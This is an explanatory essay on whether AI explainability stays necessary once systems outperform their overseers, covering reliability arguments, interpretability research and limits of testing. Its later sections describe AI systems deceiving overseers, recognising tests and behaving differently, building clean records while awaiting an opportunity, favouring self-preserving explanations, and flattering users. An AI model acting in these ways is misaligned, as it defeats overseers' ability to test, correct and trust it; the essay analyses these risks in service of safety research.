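# Whether explainability remains necessary when AI systems become more capable than their overseers

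## The question and the terms it depends on

Explainable AI is a branch of computer science that aims to give people reasons they can follow for what an artificial intelligence system does. The field exists because engineers do not write a neural network rule by rule. They run a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and often no one, including its makers, can say how the resulting network works. While people could still do the same task themselves, they could at least compare the system's answers with their own. They can no longer do so for a growing number of tasks, and researchers disagree about whether that makes explanation more important or makes it irrelevant.

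Sceptics of explainability ask why anyone should have to understand an AI system before building it, releasing it or making it more capable. They argue that a good enough record justifies using a system nobody has explained (the reliability argument), which is one of two recurring claims in this disagreement. The neurology paper *Lost in translation* argues that if an opaque model is the best available guide to a patient's treatment, it would be hard to justify ignoring it merely because nobody can explain in plain language how it works.

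The other claim is that deception, agency and manipulation in a very capable system could take forms that no human could follow even if they tried. *Deception* here means causing someone to hold a false belief because that belief serves the system's objective. *Agency* means choosing actions over time in pursuit of a goal, and changing them when they fail. *Manipulation* means changing someone's beliefs or choices in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends the broader thesis that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never be explainable, even in principle.

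The sceptics question whether people need explanations, while the claim about hidden traits concerns whether people could have them. Both claims could be true. In that case, a rule requiring explanations would effectively ban the most capable systems. Without the rule, people would be relying on a system's track record, and a deceptive system could have built up a good one on purpose.

### A drug its overseers could not have designed

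Suppose a company's AI system for designing drugs proposes a molecule that none of the company's chemists would have thought of, for reasons none of them can reconstruct. Someone has to decide what to do next.

The *overseer* is the person, institution or machine that must decide whether to trust, use, correct or stop the system. Here the overseers are the chemists, their managers and eventually a drug regulator. The *capability gap* is the amount by which the system outperforms its overseer on the task being overseen, so it can differ a lot from task to task. The chemists may be far worse than the system at designing molecules and still be good at reading the results of a trial.

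In this example, it is easy to confuse explaining what the molecule does in the body with explaining why the system proposed this molecule rather than another. Pharmacologists could work out its effects in the laboratory and learn nothing about why the system picked it.

*Explainability* is the degree to which a person can get understandable reasons for a system's output or behaviour. *Interpretability* is the study of what a model's internal computation represents and does. Many writers use the words interchangeably. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that few of the people asking for interpretability said precisely what they meant by it, and identified two competing notions of the term, a model whose workings people can understand and an explanation given after the fact (a "post-hoc" explanation).

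*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. Under *training opacity*, experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters. Under *inference opacity*, they cannot say why the model turns a given input into a given output. The company's chemists mostly face inference opacity, because they want to know why the model chose a particular molecule. A developer trying to fix a recurring fault would also care about training opacity.

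A *faithful explanation* matches what produced the behaviour. An explanation can be easy to follow without being faithful. Suppose the drug system comes with a paragraph stating that the molecule should block a protein involved in the disease. That may be why the molecule scored well, but *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* lists shortcuts that can also lie behind an accurate prediction in this field: how many links a protein has in the database, how popular it is in the literature, or an artefact of the way laboratories processed their samples in batches. If one of these drove the choice, the paragraph about the protein is a rationalisation, even if its chemistry is correct. Yampolskiy notes that people also rationalise, pointing to split-brain experiments in which subjects frequently make up explanations.

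*Verification* means checking that a result or property holds, with or without understanding how the result was reached. For example, a clinical trial can show that a drug proposed by an AI system works even if nobody understands the drug's mechanism or why the system chose it. But the trial covers only the patients who enrol and the effects that researchers thought to measure, and it tests the drug rather than the system. Overseers who use a run of successful trials to judge the system's next proposal are making a further inference.

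### Necessary for what?

Explanation might be necessary for a single decision to be fair. Suppose a health service uses the system to decide which patients get the new drug while supplies are short, and it turns one of them down. She may want to contest the decision, but a high overall success rate gives her no specific reasoning to dispute. The law does not always require reasons, though. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) observes that requiring human decision-makers to document their decisions is the exception. It also identifies situations in which the law might hold AI systems to a higher standard of explanation than people, and notes that designers can make a system store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly.

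Explanation might instead be necessary for releasing a system safely, because testing can miss failures. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, argues that black boxes "fail silently": an algorithm trained on one population may go badly wrong in another, and nobody notices until the harm occurs. Evidence can help determine whether explanation is necessary for this purpose. If broader testing would catch the same failures, explanation is only one way to make a release safe.

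Explainability might also be necessary for building more capable systems at all. This could mean that engineers cannot get further without understanding the systems they have, or that they should not try. Emma Engström, a researcher at the Swedish institute IFFS, leans towards the first reading in the institute's *AI's inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw*. She argues that knowing why something works is enormously more valuable than knowing how, because later knowledge can build on the explanation, and she cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr on the part such knowledge played in the Enlightenment. That is a good argument for wanting explanations, but it looks weak as a claim about what engineers can do, since AI companies have kept building more capable systems without such explanations. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand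 how our own AI creations work", as quoted by Chicago Booth. Whether companies should go on like this is still disputed, and the sceptics object to making explainability a condition for doing so.

### Who needs the explanation

The answer also depends on who is asking. In the drug example:

- The user is the doctor, who needs to know when to follow the system and when to override it.
- The person affected is the patient, who wants reasons in ordinary language and some way of answering them.
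- The auditor is the regulator or an insurer, who needs to know what could go wrong and whether the company has guarded against it.
- The developer wants to find faults and fix them, and can put up with an explanation that nobody outside the laboratory could read.

One explanation will rarely suit all four. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) points out that people can often explain an AI system's behaviour afterwards, but that perhaps only a few highly qualified humans can properly understand the result. The public wants a coherent story that fits all the system's different paths, and the paper warns that such a story may not exist. An older literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), adds the decision-makers who have to justify an analysis to shareholders and regulators, and can no longer do so when it comes from a deep network.

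Designers of explanations for users often aim at trust. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) cites several studies in which explanations increased people's trust in a system and their readiness to rely on it. Trust alone is a shaky goal. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation might increase it just as much, so auditors have to consider whether an explanation is faithful.

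### From printed rules to post-hoc explanation

Early AI systems were fairly easy to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could show which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Making the explanation faithful took little extra work because MYCIN displayed the same rules it ran. Neural networks contain no such rules, and by the 1990s researchers were studying whether they could extract rules from trained networks.

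Explainable AI became an organised field in 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme for it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe how the programme pushed post-hoc techniques into the mainstream. Two well-known ones are LIME, which approximates the black box with a simpler model near one input, and Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that mattered most to the output. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in the same year. Afroogh and colleagues say it enshrined a "right to explanation". The symptom-checker paper reads it more cautiously, as requiring meaningful information about the logic involved and, ideally, an explanation of the decision.

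Machine-learning researchers soon debated in public whether their field needs interpretability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) contains the proceedings of a symposium held on 7 December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading conference in the field. The debaters there were Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research. LeCun argued that machine learning does not need interpretability. According to one viewer of the recording, his main point was that testing is what matters in the end, and he mentioned that people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana replied that people can find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the model. He gave the example of a model for pneumonia patients that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, because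 hospitals gave them more intensive care. Earlier that year, Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) had called it dangerous to use such models in health care despite their high accuracy.

LeCun made a second argument that week, in reply to Ali Rahimi of Google, who had told the conference that machine learning had become "alchemy" (Synced, 2017). In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun wrote that in the history of technology, engineering artefacts have almost always come before the theory. He was discussing the theory of learning methods in general, not explanations of any one system's output. But his argument directly answers anyone who thinks that builders must understand first, and it has mostly been accurate since then as a description of how AI advances.

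Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, joined the sceptics in 2018. According to the symptom-checker paper, he argued that explanations are unnecessary because humans cannot explain their own neural processes either. By 2023 he had left Google, and Fortune (2023) reported his view that developers should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. The two views are logically compatible, since one might control a system without being able to explain its decisions.

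Meanwhile, people who had wanted explainable AI to work became less confident in it. Afroogh and colleagues cite papers that call the field "in trouble", a myth, or already "dead". They also cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most gave shallow and inadequate explanations. Interactive, adaptive explanations helped users most, but developers used them least.

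Afroogh and colleagues' objection is partly a matter of definition. They argue that if a simpler model matched the black box completely, the black box would count as interpretable and need no further explaining, so a post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This seems too quick, because an explanation can leave most things out and still be right about what it includes. "The system picked this molecule largely because of the shape of one binding site" might be true, checkable and useful to a chemist. The objection does hold against anyone who presents a simplified model as a complete account of the original. It is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Afroogh and colleagues criticize post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, but they still see a role for research into how models work inside. For users, they would replace explanation with verification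 by qualified experts, which is close to LeCun's 2017 position.

### Horvitz and West's narrowing window

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published "A narrowing window to understand AI", an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL. Horvitz and West warn that without a sustained effort, people may come to depend on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). Horvitz had already written in his essay *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles beneath them, but there he called the period exciting.

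They name several trends, which TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* sets out along with their proposals:

- AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding. People still see the results, but the mechanisms get harder to explain (*operational opacity*). Horvitz and West want systems that contribute to their own development to generate explanations and supporting information that humans can examine.
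- AI agents communicate more and more with one another, and their exchanges could drift away from human language and patterns of reasoning (*interactional opacity*). The editorial asks researchers to study these networks closely and to encourage forms of communication that people can still read.
- Agents that stay with a person for a long time can build up detailed models of that person, including fears and the need to belong. Human understanding of the agents moves in the opposite direction.
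- Models may recognise when someone is testing them and give the answers that the evaluators expect. Horvitz and West therefore want tests closer to real use, alongside the traditional benchmarks.

They ask only that people keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, not that anyone understand every parameter, and they expect even partial understanding to help catch risks early. Pettersen, who reads the editorial as a problem of practical philosophy, suggests a similar standard. A system is intelligible in practice when people can ask the questions that matter to its use and get answers: what information an assessment rests on, what the designers optimised for, how uncertain the answer is, and who is responsible for harm. The drug company could answer some of these from its own files, without studying the model's internals, but those files would not show whether the system had chosen its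 molecule because of a shortcut in the data.

Horvitz and West also raise what they call a "more subtle" possibility, that people will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI. If they are right, the sceptics' question may be an early sign of this. A sceptic would presumably reply that people also lost interest in how aspirin works, and that this did most of them no harm.

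## Philosophical arguments on whether a reliable system must be explained

LeCun's aspirin example belongs to an argument that philosophers have since worked out in some detail. In general form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People may rely on a system's results if the system gets them right often enough.
2. They can find out how often that is by testing the system and keeping a record of its use, without knowing how it works.
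3. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain has a cost, which in medicine means missed diagnoses and wrong treatments.
4. Therefore overseers may use the more accurate system without an explanation, and when the stakes are high they probably should.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) compares this reasoning to John Rawls's account of criminal trials, on which a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Most replies leave premise 2 alone and dispute the other two. This is understandable, because the debate has mostly been about medicine and public services, where experts can still judge many of the results. But a large capability gap between AI systems and their overseers casts doubt on premise 2.

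### Medicine that works for unknown reasons

According to Buijsman, Alex John London argued in 2019 that there is no reason to demand more explanation from an AI system than from a doctor, since doctors have often had no theory of why their treatments work and people explain their own decisions badly. London thinks that when the causes of a disease are poorly understood, preferring explainable systems to accurate ones can harm patients, because some will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

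Medicine offers other examples besides aspirin that support his argument. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong.

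Caruana's pneumonia model, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, looks like a counterexample to the reliability argument. A defender can answer that the model correctly predicted deaths under the care hospitals normally gave, and that the error would have been to use those predictions to decide who needs care. On this view, a hospital should test a model on the exact decision it will inform. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't address how people would discover the error. Someone who can read the model can spot the asthma rule before any patient is at risk. A trial of the decision would also expose the error, but only after some asthmatics had received too little care.

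In his own reply, Buijsman grants, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. But a person who has seen the system's output usually makes the decision that affects the patient, and Buijsman cites experiments in which people overrode good advice or stopped checking bad advice. An accurate system can therefore fail to improve the final decisions, or make them worse. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly treats opacity as a problem of whether a medical model still works on new patients and whether clinicians make good decisions with it. Explanations might help people judge when to follow the system, but Buijsman admits that most of the explanation tools researchers have tried made little difference. He infers that those tools failed to give people real understanding, which is plausible but leaves only a few studies to support his view.

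This reply also becomes weaker as the capability gap grows, because a consistent sceptic can propose removing the person in the loop if that person makes the results worse. Buijsman accepts that there is no outcome-based argument against an opaque system that gives better results despite all these difficulties.

Buijsman's remaining outcome-based argument is that explanations are useful after a mistake. A patient who accepts all the facts behind a decision may still dispute the reasoning, but she cannot do so without knowing what it was. Developers need to know the cause of a mistake to prevent it from happening again. Sometimes they can guess the cause from the outputs, as when Tesla's driving software classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, but Buijsman expects most errors to be subtler. He concedes that knowing the cause may not be enough, since developers have few ways to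 change a network besides retraining it.

### Computational reliabilism

London's argument leaves open what a good enough record consists of. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a fuller answer with a theory called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that researchers may believe an AI system's results when they come from a reliable process, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may trust a dose because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation. They take four things as signs of reliability:

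- Verification and validation. In the narrow sense they use, verification compares the system's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of specialists about the system and its results.

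The last item means that the theory requires more than accuracy. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people for criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but computational reliabilism would still reject it because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against the usual alternative, which is to use a second program to explain the first. Suppose a black box A classifies a mole as malignant, and a program P produces a heat map to show the doctor why. The doctor needs a reason to believe that P describes A correctly. But P is opaque too, so the question of trust has only moved from A to P. This seems right as an objection to accepting explanations without evidence. It is a weaker objection to explanation itself, because researchers can test P on systems whose workings they already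 know, and P can build up its own track record. Durán and Jongsma themselves end up proposing transparency as a further sign of reliability.

Their formal definition is weaker than the chemotherapy example suggests. It requires that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that has been lucky so far. A dosing system could meet that condition and still be wrong far too often to be usable.

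They also say that being entitled to believe a result does not entitle anyone to act on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first. In a published response, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between belief and action.

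Maya Krishnan's *Against interpretability* (2020) extends the reliability argument beyond medicine. According to Buijsman, she considers three reasons for wanting interpretable systems and finds none sufficient. The first is that decision-makers need a justification for their decisions. Like Durán and Jongsma, she replies that reliability provides one.

The second reason for requiring explanations is that they expose discrimination. Krishnan answers that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and that developers can correct it without interpreting the model. This is a strong point, because an auditor who knows nothing about a lending system's internals can still compare how often it refuses men and women. However, the auditor has to think of the comparison first. Comparing error rates is also harder than comparing refusal rates, because someone has to know which refusals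 were mistakes.

The third reason is that people need a way to combine their own judgement with the system's output when the two differ. Krishnan thinks knowing which features the system considered is enough. Buijsman doubts this, because in most experiments, tools that show people the important features have not improved their decisions.

### Whether AI faces a stricter standard than people

Hinton's remark that people cannot explain their own neural processes is a short version of a more careful argument. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan worry that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that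 opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is true, the concern that AI systems should be more transparent is mistaken. The argument concludes that this concern is mistaken.

Some psychological research supports the diagnosis. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

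Hill accepts the first step but rejects the second, because human and artificial opacity hide different things. People's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and in similar environments, so they are fairly stable and similar from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and their makers train them on very different data for different goals. Hill gives the example of a machine that turns the universe into paper clips. Nobody worries that a human official will do this, however poorly she explains herself. If an AI system might do it, showing that the system explains itself as well as the official does not remove the worry. Hill makes the same point about prejudice, arguing that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an AI system could find new ways to be racist and hide them better.

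Hill quotes a partial answer from Zerilli and his co-authors, who suggest that biased machines could get compulsory software upgrades, much as professionals have to take continuing education. That would work for known faults, but Hill is worried about faults nobody has thought of.

Hill's standard does not depend on whether the decision-maker is human, which counts in his favour. He would also refuse to trust a new kind of human whose hidden processes were as varied and as indifferent to human concerns as an AI system's might be. But his premises do not fully support his conclusion, because opacity of an unfamiliar kind is a reason to want more assurance before using a system, and transparency is only one source of assurance. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, but only for two kinds of situation.

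### Reasons owed to the people affected

Some philosophers reject premise 1. Buijsman calls their arguments procedural, because they would hold even if every outcome were right. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which requires people to know how a decision works so that they can pursue their goals within the rules and later hold someone to account for a mistake or an unfair result. Vaassen emphasizes autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals. Seth Lazar treats the issue as political, because AI systems give some people power over others, and in a democracy that power needs to be legitimate as well as beneficial.

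Improving a system's accuracy does not answer any of these arguments, but they apply only to decisions about people. If a drug company cannot say why its system proposed one molecule and not another, no one is less able to advocate for themselves.

They also may not require anyone to explain a system's internals. Loi and colleagues, and Buijsman in earlier work, have proposed publishing a system's goals, how its designers turned those goals into specifications, and how well the system meets them. People can use that information to object to the system as a whole, but someone whose claim the system has rejected still cannot dispute the reasoning in their own case.

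Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI, because courts and legislators have to oversee specialists whose work they cannot easily follow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces the problem in the United States to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during deliberations over one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo argues that outsiders cannot meaningfully review or contest a government action they cannot understand or attribute to anyone.

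He proposes that when agencies use AI, courts should defer to audits instead of expertise. The courts would check that the agency had evaluated its systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This is closer to the sceptics' position than it sounds, because an audit can establish how well a system performs without explaining each output.

Buijsman's proposal is that people should be able to explain the *decision*, even if nobody can explain the system that helped with it. He gives examples of how to arrange this:

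- One AI system for sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests, and leaves the diagnosis to clinicians. They can explain the diagnosis entirely from the test results.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently. If either found something suspicious, the patient went for further tests.
- A health insurer lets its system pay high-scoring claims automatically. An employee examines the rest without AI assistance, so there is always a person who can explain a rejection.

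This solution is attractive where it works, and it seems to meet most of the procedural demands, because a person can still make a competent decision without relying on the system's answer. But if the system is much better than anyone at the decision itself, rather than just at a preliminary step, keeping it in a supporting role gives up some of the accuracy that London wanted to protect. A system in a supporting role also still influences the decision. If the sepsis system never suggested a particular test, the clinicians could give a true and complete account of their diagnosis without noticing that the test was missing.

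### Explanation as a race against complexity

Whether or not people should want explanations, Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, doubts that they can keep getting them. An explanation has to be short enough not to overwhelm the reader, but anything shorter than a full listing of the model's parameters and activations leaves something out. As models grow, explanations of the same length therefore have to leave out more.

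He adds that the training data is too large to examine. ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million labelled images, contained racist and homophobic labels for years before researchers examined them. He calculates that, at thirty seconds an image, fifty people working eight hours a day would need nearly 300 days to check every label.

Sarkar is fairly unconcerned about explanations falling behind AI capabilities. He argues that useful models usually arrive before anyone can explain them, and that some are useful even though they are wrong. For centuries, astronomers accurately predicted the movements of the planets with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. He adds that explanations require money and computing power, and that most uses of AI are mundane. He makes an exception for applications where errors have serious consequences, and notes that a general-purpose model may be used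 for both.

The compression argument proves less than it might seem to, because an explanation can omit nearly everything and still be useful, provided it keeps what the overseer needs to know. Sarkar himself points out that the equations of fluid dynamics ignore the particles that make up a fluid and still describe much of its behaviour. Researchers cannot infer from the ratio of parameters to words whether a question about a very large model, such as "is it trying to mislead us?", has a short, true answer, so they have to investigate.

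Potts (2025), a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, is more hopeful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts answers the claim that understanding neural networks is impossible by pointing out that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. The comparison also supports London's argument, since biologists have studied the human body for centuries and doctors still prescribe drugs whose mechanism is uncertain.

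Potts argues that AI urgently needs scientific theories, because deep causal theories lead to new techniques and products in engineering as well as in science. He is responding to people who think analysis is overrated and engineers should just keep improving their models. He also argues that interpretability research has already improved models, though other critics say it has not. He counts careful study of how networks learn and behave as part of the field, a broad definition that includes much work LeCun would probably call engineering.

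Potts finds it hardest to answer the complaint that interpretability has not made AI safer. His example is the "extreme sycophancy" of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. Potts wrote in August 2025 that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects these tests to start failing as the stakes rise and more people try to defeat them.

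### Amodei's safety argument

Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive system would try to look honest. Training could give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power that its developers never intended. Developers look for such tendencies by interacting with the model, which Amodei compares to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He concludes that developers need a way to examine the model itself, something like a brain scan, before models become very powerful.

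In April 2025, Dario Amodei was not confident that interpretability would be ready in time for very powerful AI. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced models within five to ten years. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

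His proposals were milder than that phrase suggests. He wanted more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China that might gain a year or two. He thought it did not yet make sense to require companies to scan their models, because it was unclear what a law should specify. So even he, at least in 2025, did not propose making explanation a condition of release. He also acknowledges that his company has a commercial stake in interpretability.

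The argument lacks a reason to trust the interpretability tools themselves, which is where Durán and Jongsma would look for a gap. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and others tried to find it, some of them using interpretability tools. If overseers trust a tool because it keeps finding planted flaws, they are trusting it for its reliability. That may still be an improvement, since overseers know the right answer when they have planted the flaw themselves.

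He also wants interpretability tools to remain an independent check. If developers train a model to look good under a tool, the tool's readings lose their value. He advises against training production models directly on what the tools show, and against consulting them too often during a single training run.

### When the system is more capable than its overseers

A simple calculation shows what a clean record can establish. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and overseers test it on 3,000 independent cases drawn from those same uses. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

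$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.000998$$

A perfect score on the 3,000 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 failures a day if people use the system a million times a day. To bring that upper bound down to one failure a day, the overseers would need about three million trials without a failure. Whether 1,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on the use, and a human workforce might well do worse. Even this bound rests on conditions that may not hold.

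Overseers have to be able to *recognise failures*. If they catch only one in ten, the same clean record is consistent with a failure rate up to ten times higher, or about 10,000 failures a day, and if they catch none, it puts no limit on the rate. The capability gap can prevent overseers from recognising failures, but it affects some tasks more than others. The chemists in the earlier example cannot judge their system's reasons for choosing a molecule, but they can see whether patients recover. People can also see whether a chess engine wins, and they can check some proofs they could never have found. Failures in a long-term economic plan or a million lines of code are much harder to recognise, because the harm may appear years later or look like bad luck.

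The capability gap between AI systems and their overseers affects some of the four signs of reliability more than others. People can still compare a system's results with experimental data as long as they can run the experiment. They cannot compare its results with known solutions when nobody has solved the problem. Robustness analysis can show that an answer is stable, but a stable answer may still be wrong. A history of use is evidence of reliability only to the extent that people could notice the system's errors.

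Expert judgement is weakened most when a system is more capable than its overseers. Experts can reject the face-scanning system because they know more about the causes of crime than it has learned. If a system relied on a real pattern that no expert had discovered, they might reject it for the same reason, or have no view on it. Durán and Jongsma wrote in 2021 that human expertise "for now" had no equal in automated decision-making. Their defence of black boxes relies on that assumption, since they want experts to stay at the centre of medical decisions.

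Tests also have to resemble actual use. If a system is used a million times a day and 1% of those uses happen under conditions that the trials left out, all 10,000 could fail without changing the test results. This problem exists even without a capability gap between the system and its overseers. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A gap makes the problem worse indirectly, because people give more capable systems longer and more varied tasks, including some that nobody has done before. Developers also replace their models often, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

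Tests also become a poorer guide to how a system will behave in use when people deliberately look for its weaknesses. Amodei notes that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, and that developers can discover them only by trial and error. A successful trick that ordinary users would enter once in a billion prompts will turn up far more often once someone finds and shares it.

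Finally, the system must *not behave differently when tested*. Horvitz and West warn that an AI system might be able to tell when it is being tested. Medicine has never had this problem with aspirin or lithium, because a drug molecule cannot tell a clinical trial from ordinary treatment. The risk depends on whether the system is better at recognising tests than its overseers are at disguising them, and this ability may not match its skill at the task. A chess engine far stronger than any human player does not recognise that it is being tested, while a mediocre general-purpose assistant might work it out from the wording of a question.

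More trials help with this last condition only if the system cannot tell them from real use. If it can, three million clean trials may show only how it behaves in trials. Asking the system to explain itself does not help much either, because its answer is more behaviour of the same kind. Sarkar imagines a future model that learns to favour explanations which keep it running. Overseers of such a model would need evidence it cannot easily shape, which would have to come from interpretability or records of actual use. However, a system waiting for a rare opportunity would have a good record until the opportunity came.

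## Philosophical arguments on whether deception, agency and manipulation can exceed human understanding

If a deceptive system can build a good record on purpose, its overseers have reason to look for the deception itself. Some writers doubt that people could always understand what they found. They argue that the limits of human memory, attention and reasoning make some lines of thought too long or intricate for anyone to follow, and that a system's ways of deceiving people, pursuing goals and influencing choices become more elaborate as it becomes more capable. In their view, nothing makes this growth stop at the limit of human understanding, so a sufficiently capable system could do these things in ways that cannot be explained in any form a human can follow.

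The argument's starting point is hard to dispute. Its claim about elaborateness is less certain, since skilled human liars often tell simple lies, and a plain false statement might also work best for a very capable system. There is a bigger gap just before the conclusion. As with Sarkar's point about growing models, an elaborate process may still have a short and useful description, so the argument also has to show that deception, agency and manipulation have none, and most of the disagreement is about this step.

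### What the system cannot explain and what people cannot comprehend

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy makes two claims. *Unexplainability* means that certain decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. Taken literally, the definitions are nearly the same, but unexplainability concerns what a system can produce, while incomprehensibility concerns what a person can understand.

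Yampolskiy's example of unexplainability is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and the network's weights would tell the applicant nothing useful. Naming only the one or two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. Yampolskiy also appeals to theorems about data compression and mathematical proof, but the example is enough to support his point.

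To illustrate incomprehensibility, he compares people faced with a superintelligent system to children asking where babies come from. Adults give a greatly simplified answer or tell a story about a stork, because the child could not follow the full explanation. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach for everyone, since nobody has ever scored that high, and that the practical barrier may be much lower. IQ is a weak way to locate the limit, because it ranks people against each other and does not measure how hard an idea is. People also understand things in groups. Probably nobody understands every part of a modern airliner, but the companies that build airliners can still find out why one crashed.

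The two claims imply different remedies. If a system cannot explain its own decision, an interpretability researcher might still work out an explanation from the system's internal computation. If people cannot understand the explanation they receive, they may need more time, more training or a division of labour.

Much of the argument depends on the phrase "100% accurate". An applicant refused a mortgage may only want to know whether she would have got it if she had earned £5,000 more. The bank can answer her by running the network again with the higher income. That answer can be completely accurate while leaving out nearly everything about the network.

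In a shorter version of the paper, Mind Matters' *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, Yampolskiy concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. His own example of a chess system counts against this. The system explains why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. A strong player could follow that explanation, which is accurate and non-trivial. Yampolskiy could reply that it shows why the move is good but not how the system found it. But then he is using "explanation" in two senses, since the mortgage example is about what produced a decision and the chess example is about whether the decision is correct. Overseers who suspect deception need to know what produced the behaviour, which they can't learn from a proof that a move wins.

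Yampolskiy also thinks advanced systems could easily give people believable lies as explanations. This follows from his comparison with children, since people who can only receive simplified explanations may be unable to tell an honest one from a lie like the story that storks bring babies. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he repeats both definitions and quotes Bill Hibbard's warning that people who cannot comprehend an AI's thoughts "will not be able to sort out the effect of any conflicts" between its interests and theirs.

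### Concepts and behaviour beyond human reach

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar worry in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, where he writes that superhuman systems may process information using concepts and patterns of thought that people are in no position to understand. He treats this as an open possibility, whereas Yampolskiy claims to have shown an impossibility.

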